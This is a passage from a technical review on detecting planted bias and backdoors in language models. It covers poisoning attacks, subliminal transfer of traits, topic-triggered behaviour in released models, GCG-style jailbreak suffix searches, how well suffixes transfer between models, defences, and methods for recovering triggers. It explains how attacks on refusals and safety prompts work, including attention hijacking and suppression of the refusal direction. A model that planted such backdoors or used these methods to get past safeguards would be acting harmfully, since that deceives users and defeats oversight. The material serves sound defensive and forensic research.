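| 15,000 | 200 | 66.1 | 7.40 | 2.43 | 1.82 |

The largest dose clearly affected the smaller model, much more so in African American English. The results for the larger model are erratic. Its toxicity was below the unpoisoned level at four of the six doses, including the dose of 200 poisoned examples among 15,000. This table doesn't support Abbas and colleagues' conclusion that larger models are more susceptible.

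They also used GPT-4o to check for stereotypes, and it found many in answers with low toxicity scores. A toxicity classifier is therefore not enough on its own, since it may pass a polite answer that treats the user as unintelligent. But the scoring was not blind, because GPT-4o was given each prompt, which showed the dialect, and a list of racial stereotypes to look for.

### Traits passed on through unrelated data

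A bias can also spread through data that seems unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved owls, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output containing anything other than numbers and trained a "student" from the same base model on the remaining lists. When asked about animals, the student often named owls.

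Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights fixed. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. The rate before training was 8.9%.

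Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with a training speed suited to each size of add-on. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher biased toward cats, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. Full fine-tuning could also pass on the bias but needed far more data. Calling this transfer an artifact therefore seems too strong, though it clearly depends on how the student is trained. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the same kind of transfer in models that process images.

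A related method keeps only the comparisons in an existing preference dataset that best fit the desired bias, without producing any new data. Every example is genuine, so an investigator could read them all and find nothing false. Comparing the selection with the full dataset would at least show that someone had left examples out.

Subliminal learning also makes it harder to judge whether a bias was intended. A developer who trains a model on another model's output may pass on its bias unknowingly, even if someone planted that bias on purpose. The student model may retain a trace of the bias's origin. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), researchers biased a teacher model by adding a fixed vector to its internal computation, and part of that vector later appeared in the student.

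### When the developer is the attacker

A developer who wants to influence users doesn't have to keep the number of poisoned examples small to avoid notice, as an outsider does. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) studied the developer's case in more than 1,000 evaluations, with poisoned examples making up 5%, 33%, 50% or all of the fine-tuning data. They mainly used the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, an older open model, and the same three topics as Yan and colleagues.

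They compared two ways of switching the bias on. In the word-based attacks, the model was meant to give slanted answers only when certain words appeared in a question about the topic, which makes them backdoors. In the semantic attacks, any question about the topic was enough. GPT-5-nano rated the negativity of each answer from 0 to 1, and the unaltered model scored 0.13. The table shows averages over all topics and amounts of poison. Each attack has two figures because the researchers also tried joining the slanted answers to ordinary ones.

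| Attack | What switches the bias on | Negativity after negative training | Negativity after positive training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite Backdoor Attack | Several words together | 0.21 and 0.17 | 0.11 and 0.12 |
| EmbedX | Words | 0.22 and 0.21 | 0.12 and 0.12 |
| Virtual Prompt Injection | The topic | 0.37 and 0.48 | 0.11 and 0.11 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The topic | 0.21 and 0.21 | 0.13 and 0.14 |
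| Preference tuning | The topic | 0.29 and 0.26 | 0.15 and 0.15 |

Das and colleagues conclude that semantic triggers are generally better than word-based ones at inducing negative bias. Most of the difference comes from Virtual Prompt Injection, a semantic attack that used training answers from GPT-4, while the other attacks used answers from Llama 2 itself. The other semantic attacks averaged 0.21 to 0.29, and the word-based attacks averaged 0.17 to 0.22. Better training text may therefore explain much of the difference.

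Inducing a bias mostly left the models' general ability intact. The unaltered model answered 46% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and most biased models scored within five percentage points of that. Preference tuning produced the most negative result, 0.61 for Biden, but that model scored only 21% on MMLU, about what guessing would achieve. Two defences weakened the biases, but one reduced the model's general ability and the other required running a second model.

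#### Why negative bias seemed easier to plant

Positive training never brought negativity below 0.10, which was only 0.03 under the starting level. Das and colleagues give two explanations. The first, which Yan and colleagues also proposed, is that the model was already positive and had little room to become more so.

The other is that the positive training answers were harder to learn. Before training, the model's perplexity was higher on the positive answers than on the negative ones: 6.07 against 5.59 for abortion, 7.24 against 5.39 for Biden, and 7.53 against 6.03 for OpenAI. The negative answers were therefore more predictable to the model, so training had less to change. This is somewhat odd, because the model's own answers were so positive. The positive examples may have been more gushing than anything it would normally write, but the researchers did not test this.

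The scoring scale is probably part of the reason. A score of 0 meant "no negativity", so a neutral answer and an enthusiastic one could both get 0. The score started at 0.13, so it could rise by 0.87 but fall by only 0.13, however enthusiastic the model became.

Other results also suggest that negative bias isn't always easier to plant. In Yan and colleagues' experiment, the share of positive answers about abortion rose by 37.5 percentage points from 35.5%, while the share of negative answers rose by only 22 points. Baumgärtner and colleagues' reward model learned to prefer positive mentions more strongly than negative ones. A tester should look for both positive and negative bias, using a scale that distinguishes praise from neutrality.

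### Topic-bound behaviour in released models

Researchers have found that some models released by companies answer differently depending on the topic. Outsiders usually can't see these models' training data, so they have little evidence of intent.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) tested four Chinese models with requests that were identical except for the political subject. When the models did not comply, they usually refused outright in English but often deflected in Chinese, for example by sending the user to official channels. Deflections made up 23% of the Chinese-language answers to political requests and 2% of the English ones, so a test that counted only refusals in English would miss much of the behaviour. Because only the subject changed, the test can show that the subject affects the answer, but not who decided that it should.

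Overall refusal rates are even less useful for detecting an induced bias. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) used text from Wikipedia and found that DeepSeek, a Chinese model, refused 2.5% of the time in English and 2.7% in Chinese, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the time. The models differed in which topics they refused, and DeepSeek's included freedom of speech in China and the persecution of intellectuals.

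Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, looked for such topics inside the model. They trained a reference model to reproduce the suspect model's internal vectors on ordinary prompts, then looked for prompts where the two models' vectors still differed. In Qwen2.5, politically sensitive questions about China stood out by about five standard deviations. In an older DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights, they stood out by less than one. In eight deliberately backdoored models, the triggers stood out by 7 to 205 standard deviations. Haselhorst and colleagues say this comparison cannot establish intent, because any other effect of training could produce the same difference.

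The best evidence of intent comes from outside the models. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site, notes that Chinese rules require AI systems to follow "core socialist values" and ban content that may undermine national unity. Developers therefore probably trained in at least some of these refusals on purpose, though the rules do not show that they planned any particular answer.

#### Insecure code after political terms

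CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned subjects sensitive to the Chinese government. Uren (2025) explains that the security company's researchers first gave models a plain coding task, then repeated it with added context, a political term or both. According to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*, they used 50 tasks and 121 variations of the wording, and ran each combination five times, for 30,250 tests.

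DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt contained no such terms, and in 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet (The Hacker News, 2025). That is a rise of 8.2 percentage points, or a relative increase of 43%.

The design implies 250 answers for each variation. If the 19% also came from 250 independent answers, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. That is weak evidence with 120 variations to compare with the baseline, because several would differ this much by chance. CrowdStrike found similar effects with other terms, including Uyghurs and Falun Gong, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

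If someone had planted this behaviour, it would be a backdoor, because insecure code is unrelated to the topic. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that it was probably unintentional, and that training the model to comply with censorship rules may have created the association. This is plausible, but the tests measured only the code, so they cannot confirm it.

Websites written to influence chatbots may also cause a slant. They may do so through the training data, as in Graf and colleagues' experiments, or through pages that the chatbot finds while answering. An investigator can rule out the second route by turning off web search. If the slant remains, it is in the model, but the websites may not have caused it.

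### A matched-prompt test

To test a model for a bias, an investigator can ask it the same questions about different names. For example, a prompt might ask for the case for and against investing in a company, naming the suspected target in some copies and similar companies in others. Yan and colleagues ran a similar test with questions that differed only in topic. Open-ended questions work best, because a narrower request, such as one for a politician's achievements, leaves little room for a negative slant. If the suspected bias is against a dialect, the prompts should differ in dialect but keep the same meaning.

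Real companies differ, so a model may have good reason to criticise one more than another. A trusted reference model helps to allow for this. Let $s$ be the share of negative answers. The estimated bias is

$$B = (s_{\text{target}} - s_{\text{others}})_{\text{suspect}} - (s_{\text{target}} - s_{\text{others}})_{\text{reference}}$$

If the suspect model is negative about the target in 30% of answers and about similar companies in 20%, and the reference model's figures are 22% and 20%, then $B$ is (30 − 20) − (22 − 20) = 8 percentage points. If both models learned the same bias from shared data, that bias cancels out of $B$. An investigator who suspects the developer should therefore use a reference model from a different developer.

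The test should also include everyday prompts that never mention the target, to see whether it appears in the answers anyway. When Feng and colleagues asked for a favourite animal in one word, many of their student models output "Qwen", the name of the base model, but the planted animal still appeared in their ordinary answers. The investigator should test with the system prompt and languages that will be used in deployment, since both can affect whether a bias appears.

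#### Blind scoring

Whoever scores the answers should not know which model wrote them or which name is under suspicion. A program can replace every name with the same placeholder and shuffle the answers before a person or another model scores them. Details in some answers will still reveal the name, so the investigator should also have people check a sample.

Scoring errors make a real bias look smaller. Baumgärtner and colleagues' automatic scorer matched human judgments on 90.2% of 480 answers. If a scorer with that accuracy makes errors equally often in both directions, a true difference of 10 percentage points will look like about 8.

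#### How many prompts to use

Suppose the investigator wants to detect a rise in negative answers from 20% to 30%. A common standard is to accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and to require an 80% chance of finding a real difference of that size, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of prompts needed for each name is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

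where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to the 80% power. Filling in the numbers gives

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.16 + 0.21)}{0.01} \approx 290$$

The investigator needs about 290 prompts about the target and 290 about the comparison. The prompts should all be different, because asking one question 290 times mostly shows how the model answers that question. With the imperfect scorer described above, the number rises to about 500 for each.

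Adding a reference model also raises the number of prompts needed, because the estimate then includes chance variation from four sets of answers. If the reference model gives negative answers 20% of the time about both names, the investigator needs about 540 prompts in each set. A bias as large as the one Yan and colleagues planted about OpenAI would show up in a few dozen prompts, but distinguishing a 20% rate of negative answers from a 22% rate would take about 6,500 for each name.

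#### Testing many topics

An investigator who doesn't know the target may have to test many topics, and some will look biased by chance. With 100 unbiased topics and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test will flag about five. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of topics, giving a threshold of 0.05% for each. Detecting the same rise from 20% to 30% then takes about 690 prompts for each name.

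The investigator can use fewer prompts by testing in two rounds. The first round screens all 100 topics with 290 prompts for each name, and the second tests the flagged topics again with new prompts. If five topics are flagged, the second round needs a threshold of 1% and about 430 prompts for each name, and the two rounds together take less than half as many prompts as a single round. But a real bias has to be detected in both rounds, so with an 80% chance of detection in each, the investigator would find it only 64% of the time.

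## Finding adversarial triggers in a model nobody has altered

A search program can find adversarial triggers in a model that nobody has altered, so a strange string in a log does not prove that the model has a backdoor. To judge where a string came from, an investigator needs to know how the searches work, what the strings do inside a model, and how often a string found on one model works on another.

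### How the search works

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, defined a universal adversarial trigger as a sequence of tokens that causes a chosen output when someone adds it to any input from a dataset. It is the string $t^*$ that makes the average loss as small as possible:

$$t^* = \arg\min_{t}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathcal{L}(\tilde y,\, f(t \oplus x))\big]$$

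Here $x$ is an input, $t \oplus x$ is that input with the string $t$ added, $f$ is the model and $\tilde y$ is the output the attacker wants. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the model gives $\tilde y$ a high probability. Averaging the loss over many inputs makes the string universal, because a string that worked on only one input would have a high average loss.

In a toy example, a model gives each token in a film review a score, adds up the scores, and classifies the review as positive if the total is above zero. Three reviews have totals of 1, 2 and 3. The vocabulary also contains a token that scores −1.1, perhaps because it appeared in a few negative reviews. Adding one copy of it to each review changes the totals to −0.1, 0.9 and 1.9, which flips only the first review. Adding three copies changes them to −2.3, −1.3 and −0.3, so the model classifies every review as negative. If the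 loss for a review with total $s$ is $\log(1+e^s)$, three copies reduce the average loss from 2.16 to 0.30.

The search is easy in this example because the attacker can look up the token with the lowest score. In a language model, a token's effect depends on the tokens around it, so there is no fixed list of scores to consult. Trying every string is infeasible because a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ strings of 20 tokens.

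Adversarial triggers are easier to search for in images than in text. The gradient of the loss shows how the loss would change if each number in the input changed slightly, so an attacker can repeatedly adjust every pixel a little in the direction that helps. Text is made of discrete tokens, which can't be changed slightly. If an attacker adjusts a token's vector in the same way, the result usually falls between the vectors of real tokens and doesn't correspond to any text.

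Gradient-guided token replacement gets around this by using the gradient only to suggest swaps. If $e_i$ is the vector of the token now at position $i$ and $e'$ is the vector of a possible replacement, the swap should change the loss by roughly

$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx (e' - e_i)\cdot \nabla_{e_i}\mathcal{L}$$

A program uses this estimate to rank the possible replacements, runs the model on some of the most promising, keeps a swap that works well and repeats the process. In the film-review example the estimate would be exact, because the scores add up. In a real model it is rough and may not help much. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, found that picking replacements at random worked about as well on one small model, succeeding about 33% of the time, compared with 25% for the search that used the estimate.

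### From film reviews to chatbots

Wallace and colleagues first attacked classifiers. Adding three words to positive reviews cut a sentiment model's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%, even though the researchers had excluded words that express an opinion from the candidates. One added word reduced the accuracy to 46%, and ten reduced it to 13%.

Another task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Adding a single common word made one model label 99.43% of the sentences that did follow as contradictions. People had tended to use that word when writing contradictions for the training data, and the model had learned the association even though nobody had poisoned the data. When Wallace and colleagues skipped the search and added words with the strongest statistical link to contradictions, accuracy on the sentences that did follow fell below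 4%.

They also found a six-token string that made GPT-2, an early text generator, produce racist text. Of 100 samples from the version with 117 million weights, 63 contained an explicitly racist statement. The same string had a similar effect on a version three times as large.

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, applied the idea to chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests. Their method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), searches for a suffix to add to the request. The suffix only has to make the model begin a compliant answer, because a model that starts by agreeing usually continues. They used 25 harmful requests to find a suffix and tested it on 100 new ones. It worked on 98% of them for Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot, and on 84% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The best earlier method did equally well on Vicuna but reached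 only 35% on Llama 2.

More recent work targets reasoning models and agents. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) added short, irrelevant text to maths problems. They found the text by attacking DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model, and the same text then led more advanced reasoning models to wrong answers. Error rates tripled, according to The Decoder's *cat attack on reasoning model shows how important context engineering is*. These triggers are readable and contain no instruction, so someone reading a log could easily overlook them.

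Hofer and colleagues tested agents that read emails and files, and counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the attacker's action. Strings from a GCG search, wrapped around a plain statement of the attacker's goal, succeeded 24.1% of the time on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Readable injections written by another AI model succeeded 45.2% of the time on Qwen3-4B but only 4.7% of the time on GPT-5. Repeated attempts against GPT-5 succeeded at least once on 30% of the tasks. The rates may differ for the stronger models OpenAI has since released.

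### What the strings do inside a model

Researchers have found several internal changes that accompany a successful attack. To show that such a change causes the misbehaviour, and isn't just correlated with it, they have to alter the internal computation and see whether the output changes.

The best causal evidence concerns attention. In a chatbot's input, a few fixed tokens between the user's text and the answer mark whose turn it is. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) took 1,000 successful attacks on a small Gemma 2 model and blocked those tokens from attending to the suffix. The attacks then failed almost every time, whereas blocking other routes from the suffix had much less effect. When they copied the attention outputs at those tokens from successful attacks into failed ones with the same request, most of the failed attacks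 succeeded. The route from the suffix to those tokens is therefore necessary for these attacks and mostly sufficient.

Some suffixes work on more harmful requests than others, and one possible explanation is how strongly they dominate the final tokens in one layer. Across 350 suffixes, this dominance had a correlation of 0.55 with the number of harmful requests a suffix worked on. A search that favoured dominant suffixes also produced suffixes that worked on more requests, which supports a causal link.

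*Seeing No Evil* (2026) reports a similar intervention on a model that reads images. An altered picture drew the model's attention away from the system prompt, and the attack succeeded 88% of the time. When the researchers restored that attention without changing the picture, the success rate fell to 26%.

Diverting attention from the safety instructions may be only part of the explanation, though. *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026) describes one attention head, a unit within an attention layer, that gave 76% of its attention to a safety prompt. When five tokens were added, they drew 74% of the head's attention, and the model complied with a harmful request. But the model still refused when the researchers switched the head off completely, so what the head picks up from the added tokens seems to matter more than the loss of its attention to the safety prompt.

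#### The refusal direction

Another explanation concerns a direction in the running vector:

$$r = \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}}$$

The direction $r$ is the average vector for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) points out that a direction can separate the two kinds of request without the model using it to decide whether to refuse. Interventions can test whether the model uses it. Earlier research found that adding $r$ makes models refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes them answer harmful ones.

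That shows how refusal works, but not that adversarial suffixes work the same way. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, produced 10,000 suffixes for each of four models. Suffixes that pushed the vector further away from $r$ were more likely to work on new requests, and the size of this push was the best predictor they tested in three of the four models. Their interventions had much smaller effects. When they made the search favour a larger push, the success rate on one model rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at best.

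*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports that the refusal direction stays active in the middle layers. A suffix may therefore leave the signs of a harmful request intact there and interfere with a later step. This would fit the attention results, in which the suffix draws attention away from the request at the last few tokens.

#### Poorly trained tokens

A single token in a string can make a model behave oddly. Developers usually build the tokenizer separately from the model, using a smaller dataset, so its vocabulary can include tokens that the model rarely or never sees in training. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) finds likely examples by examining the tokenizer and the vector the model stores for each token. It warns that attackers might use these "glitch" tokens to get around safeguards, because the tokens take the model outside the conditions it was trained for.

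Related models don't necessarily share these tokens. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) found an overlap of about 34% among Llama 2 models, which use the same tokenizer, and 65% between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. An investigator should check a suspicious string for poorly trained tokens early on, since one of them may explain the strange output even if nobody planted a trigger. Splitting the text into different tokens may remove the problem, and *GlitchPatch* (2026) uses this as a repair that leaves the weights unchanged.

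### Whether a trigger works on other models

A trigger that works across inputs may not work across models, and researchers disagree mainly about how well triggers transfer between models. Zou and colleagues tested their suffixes on commercial chatbots, where they could not run the search for suffixes directly. The table shows the share of 388 harmful requests that each model complied with.

| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
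|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| With one suffix found on four open models | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| With up to four suffixes, counting any success | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The last row makes transfer look more reliable than it is for any single string, so the middle row is the better guide for an investigator who has one string from a log.

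Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the searches and tested the results on 13 open models. On Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one of the Starling models, the triggers did not increase harmful answers on average. These models' developers had used preference tuning for safety, and models with only supervised fine-tuning were much easier to attack. Triggers found on either the 7-billion-weight or the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 chatbot did not work on the other.

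Meade and colleagues say that their findings do not contradict those of Zou and colleagues. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. Scoring may explain part of the gap, because Meade and colleagues used a classifier to identify harmful answers, whereas Zou and colleagues checked for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry". *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) notes that checking for such phrases significantly overestimates success. The search is also erratic. Two of the three triggers that Meade and colleagues optimised on both Llama 2 chatbots produced no harmful answers from either.

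GPT-3.5 may also have been an unusually easy target. Zou and colleagues suggest that their suffixes transferred to it more easily because Vicuna, one of the models used in the search, had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested whether attacks transfer better between similar models, using 20 open models and 10,329 harmful prompts. Attacks that were strong on one model were more likely to work on another if the two represented ordinary text similarly. When they trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests, attacks on the imitator worked better on the original. This is causal evidence that similarity helps attacks transfer, although their prompts included many kinds of attack besides searched suffixes.

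Hofer and colleagues found the same pattern in 2026 when they took strings that worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them on other models. The strings meant to work across many tasks succeeded 47.5% of the time on Qwen3-4B and 36.0% on Qwen3-32B, but only 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and under 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Success can also depend on the direction of transfer. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes from a Llama model worked better on a Qwen model than the Qwen model's suffixes did on the Llama model.

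These experiments show that a trigger found on one model can work on another, but often does not. Transfer is more likely between similar models, though the Llama 2 results show that even closely related models may not share a trigger.

### Defences and what they cost

The simplest defence is a filter that rejects text with high perplexity. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) notes that simple checks can easily catch the ungrammatical strings that early searches produced. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) showed that natural-looking triggers are harder to detect, and a perplexity filter would probably pass the sentences that Rajeev and colleagues used. Like the filters for training data, a perplexity filter also blocks some legitimate text. If it wrongly rejected one harmless request in 200, a service with a million requests a day would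 turn away about 5,000 harmless requests daily.

Adversarial training adds known triggers to the training data, paired with the correct answers. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* explores retraining sentiment models on the triggers that its own search found. The developer has to run the searches and do the extra training. Zou and colleagues observe that developers of image models almost never use the leading defences of this sort, because they need a lot of computation, reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs and stop only a narrow range of attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents devised new search methods that succeeded on every test prompt against an adversarially trained model with 70 billion weights.

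Smoothing relies on the fragility of these strings. Robey and colleagues found in 2023 that small changes to individual characters break many attacks. A smoothing defence makes several copies of the input, changes random characters in each, runs the model on all of them and follows the majority. Suppose a trigger survives in 20% of the copies, independently. With five copies, the chance that it survives in at least three is

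$$10(0.2)^3(0.8)^2 + 5(0.2)^4(0.8) + (0.2)^5 \approx 0.058$$

or about 6%. The provider has to run the model five times for each request, and random changes can spoil an ordinary request that contains code or exact figures. A readable trigger may also survive a few typing errors.

Ben-Tov and colleagues tried weakening the attention route by scaling down the strongest 1% of the contributions from the user's text to the final tokens. The success rate of GCG suffixes fell from 60% to 9% on Gemma 2 and from 60% to 24% on Llama 3.1, while scores on two general tests dropped by no more than 2.2 percentage points. This defence has smaller downsides than the other methods, but only someone who runs the model can use it. The researchers tested it only on existing suffixes, so it might do worse against suffixes designed to evade it.

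### Telling a found trigger from a planted one

The most useful test is to try the string on a trusted reference model, but the two possible results are not equally informative. Suppose the investigator starts out thinking that the string is equally likely to be planted or found. Suppose also that a found trigger has a 30% chance of working on the reference model, and a planted one has a 1% chance. Then

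$$P(\text{planted} \mid \text{works on reference}) = \frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.30} \approx 3\%$$

$$P(\text{planted} \mid \text{fails on reference}) = \frac{0.99}{0.99 + 0.70} \approx 59\%$$

On these figures, a string that also works on the reference model is almost certainly an adversarial trigger found by search, not a planted backdoor trigger, unless both models share a backdoor. If the string fails on the reference model, it could easily be either.

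A trigger's failure to transfer is more informative when the reference model is closer to the suspect model. If a trigger that nobody planted had a 90% chance of transferring, failure would raise the probability that the trigger was planted to about 91%. The best reference is therefore the declared base model or, for a developer, the last checkpoint from before the suspected tampering. A similar model from another company is a poor substitute.

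Comparing the suspect model with the right base model can still be misleading if the supplier has legitimately fine-tuned the suspect model. *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm* (2022) found that triggers from a pretrained model were barely better than random strings after ordinary fine-tuning. A string found on the fine-tuned model might fail on the base model for the same reason. To allow for this, the investigator can fine-tune the base model on clean data of the same kind and use the result as the reference.

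The investigator should give both models the same varied prompts, with the string and with random strings of the same length, since any long nonsense string may disturb a model. They can also run a fresh search on the reference model with the same amount of computation. If that search produces different strings that are just as short and effective, finding one in the suspect model is not a sign of tampering. There appears to be no published trial of these comparisons on a mixture of planted and found triggers, so their error rates are unknown.

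## Recovering an unknown trigger from a suspect model

An investigator who finds an odd string in a log can try it on the suspect model and a reference model. Often there is no string to try, because the backdoor has never been activated or nobody kept the input that activated it. The investigator then has to work out the trigger from the model itself, which is called trigger recovery.

### Why guessing fails

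The four-token trigger in the capital-cities example is one of about $5.8 \times 10^{18}$ possible phrases of that length. Trying them all at a thousand tests a second would take about 185 million years. The investigator would also have to guess the trigger's length and use prompts that would reveal the payload. In the capital-cities model, even the right phrase has no visible effect unless the question contains a wrong guess.

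Gradient-guided search finds adversarial triggers in unaltered models, but it has done badly at finding planted ones. Khilar reports that in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition, such searches reached a recall of about 0.16, where 1 would mean recovering every trigger. Sampling sentences at random did about as well. One likely problem is that the search can end on an adversarial trigger instead of the planted one.

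A better approach is to look for traces that planting a trigger leaves in the model, and to use them to narrow the search.

### One search for each possible answer

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced an influential early method for image classifiers. It relies on the idea that a backdoor creates a shortcut. Normally, many pixels in a picture of a stop sign would have to change before a classifier labeled it as a speed-limit sign. If the classifier has a backdoor for speed-limit signs, changing the few pixels under a small sticker is enough.

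The investigator doesn't know which label the attacker chose, so the method tries each one. For a given label, it searches for a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$ that change every picture $x$ into

$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta$$

The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how much of the pattern replaces the original. The program adjusts both until nearly all pictures get the chosen label, while keeping the mask as small as it can. This gives one candidate trigger for each label. If $\delta_i$ is the size of the candidate for label $i$, and the attacker planted a trigger $T$ for label $t$, then

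$$\delta_t \le |T| \ll \min_{i \ne t} \delta_i$$

The candidate for the attacker's label can't be larger than the real trigger, because the real trigger already works. If nine labels each require about 100 changed pixels and the tenth requires 12, the tenth probably has a backdoor, and its candidate shows roughly what the trigger looks like. The candidate may be smaller than the real trigger or look different, since the program keeps only the changes required to produce the label.

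The investigator needs the model, some correctly labelled pictures and enough computing power, but does not need to know the trigger. The method assumes that the trigger is small and works on almost any picture, and that most labels have no backdoor.

Neural Cleanse suits classifiers because they have a short list of possible answers. A classifier with 43 kinds of traffic sign needs 43 searches. A language model has tens of thousands of possible next tokens, and a payload is usually several tokens or a general tendency, such as writing insecure code, that doesn't match any single output. The search also can't adjust tokens gradually, as it can pixels.

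BAIT, a 2025 scanner for language models, is closely related. It reconstructs the payload instead of the trigger, by exploiting how strongly each token of a planted sentence predicts the next. Its running time grows with vocabulary size, and it works only if the payload is a fixed sentence. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it on one group of small models, it did not finish within 24 hours.

Neural Cleanse has limits even for images. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) points out that methods of this kind look for a fixed pattern and miss triggers such as a change in the style of the whole picture. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) reports Neural Cleanse's results on BackdoorBench, a set of standard tests, on a scale where 0.5 means that a defence had no effect and 1 is ideal.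 With ten labels, it scored exactly 0.5 against five of seven attacks. On three datasets with 43 to 200 labels, it averaged between 0.83 and 0.88. The method may therefore work better with a few dozen to a few hundred labels than with ten, possibly because ten labels leave only nine others to compare a suspicious one with.

### What a planted trigger does inside a language model

The traces that Bullwinkel and colleagues found in attention and in the output distribution can help identify a trigger. In a grid that shows how much each token attends to each earlier one, an ordinary prompt fills a single triangle. A prompt with a trigger produces two triangles, one for the trigger and one for everything after it, because the tokens after the trigger attend little to it.

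Entropy measures how random the output is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{y} p(y)\,\log p(y)$$

If a model gives 100 possible next tokens equal probability, the entropy is about 4.6. If it gives 99% to one token and 1% to another, the entropy is about 0.06. A trigger that makes the model output a fixed sentence brings the entropy close to zero, but with a trigger that makes it write insecure code, the model can still write many different programs.

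Wang and colleagues' ConfGuard detector uses this sign while a model is running. It flags an answer when the model gives more than ten tokens in a row a probability above 99%. Wang and colleagues attribute this confidence to repetition. If 10% of 10,000 training examples contain the payload and training goes through the data three times, the model trains on the payload 3,000 times but on each clean answer only three times. ConfGuard caught nearly all triggered outputs in most of their tests. However, a clean model may be just as confident when it recites a well-known text, and a payload that varies between answers may never produce a long enough run of confident tokens.

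Inexact versions of a trigger often work too, which makes the search easier. Besides the small model that a single token could set off, Bullwinkel and colleagues found that versions of Llama-3.1-8B often produced the payload after any three of the trigger's five tokens. Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, was less sensitive. Some models also responded to phrases with a similar meaning. If one token is enough, an investigator could try every token in the vocabulary, which takes about 49,000 tests for a model like SmolLM2-360M. Models differ in how readily they respond to inexact triggers, though, and the researchers saw no clear pattern by size or training method.

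#### One trigger's path through Gaperon-8B

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces a trigger step by step through Gaperon-8B, an open English and French model with 8 billion weights and 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. During pretraining, the model's developers planted a harmless backdoor that makes it switch from English to French after three Latin words (nine tokens).

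To find out which parts of the model cause the switch, the researchers ran it once with the trigger and once with noise in place of the trigger's token vectors. They then repeated the noisy run, but copied in one internal part from the triggered run. If $D$ is how strongly the model favours French tokens over English ones, the contribution of that part is

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{noisy}}}{D_{\text{triggered}} - D_{\text{noisy}}} \times 100\%$$

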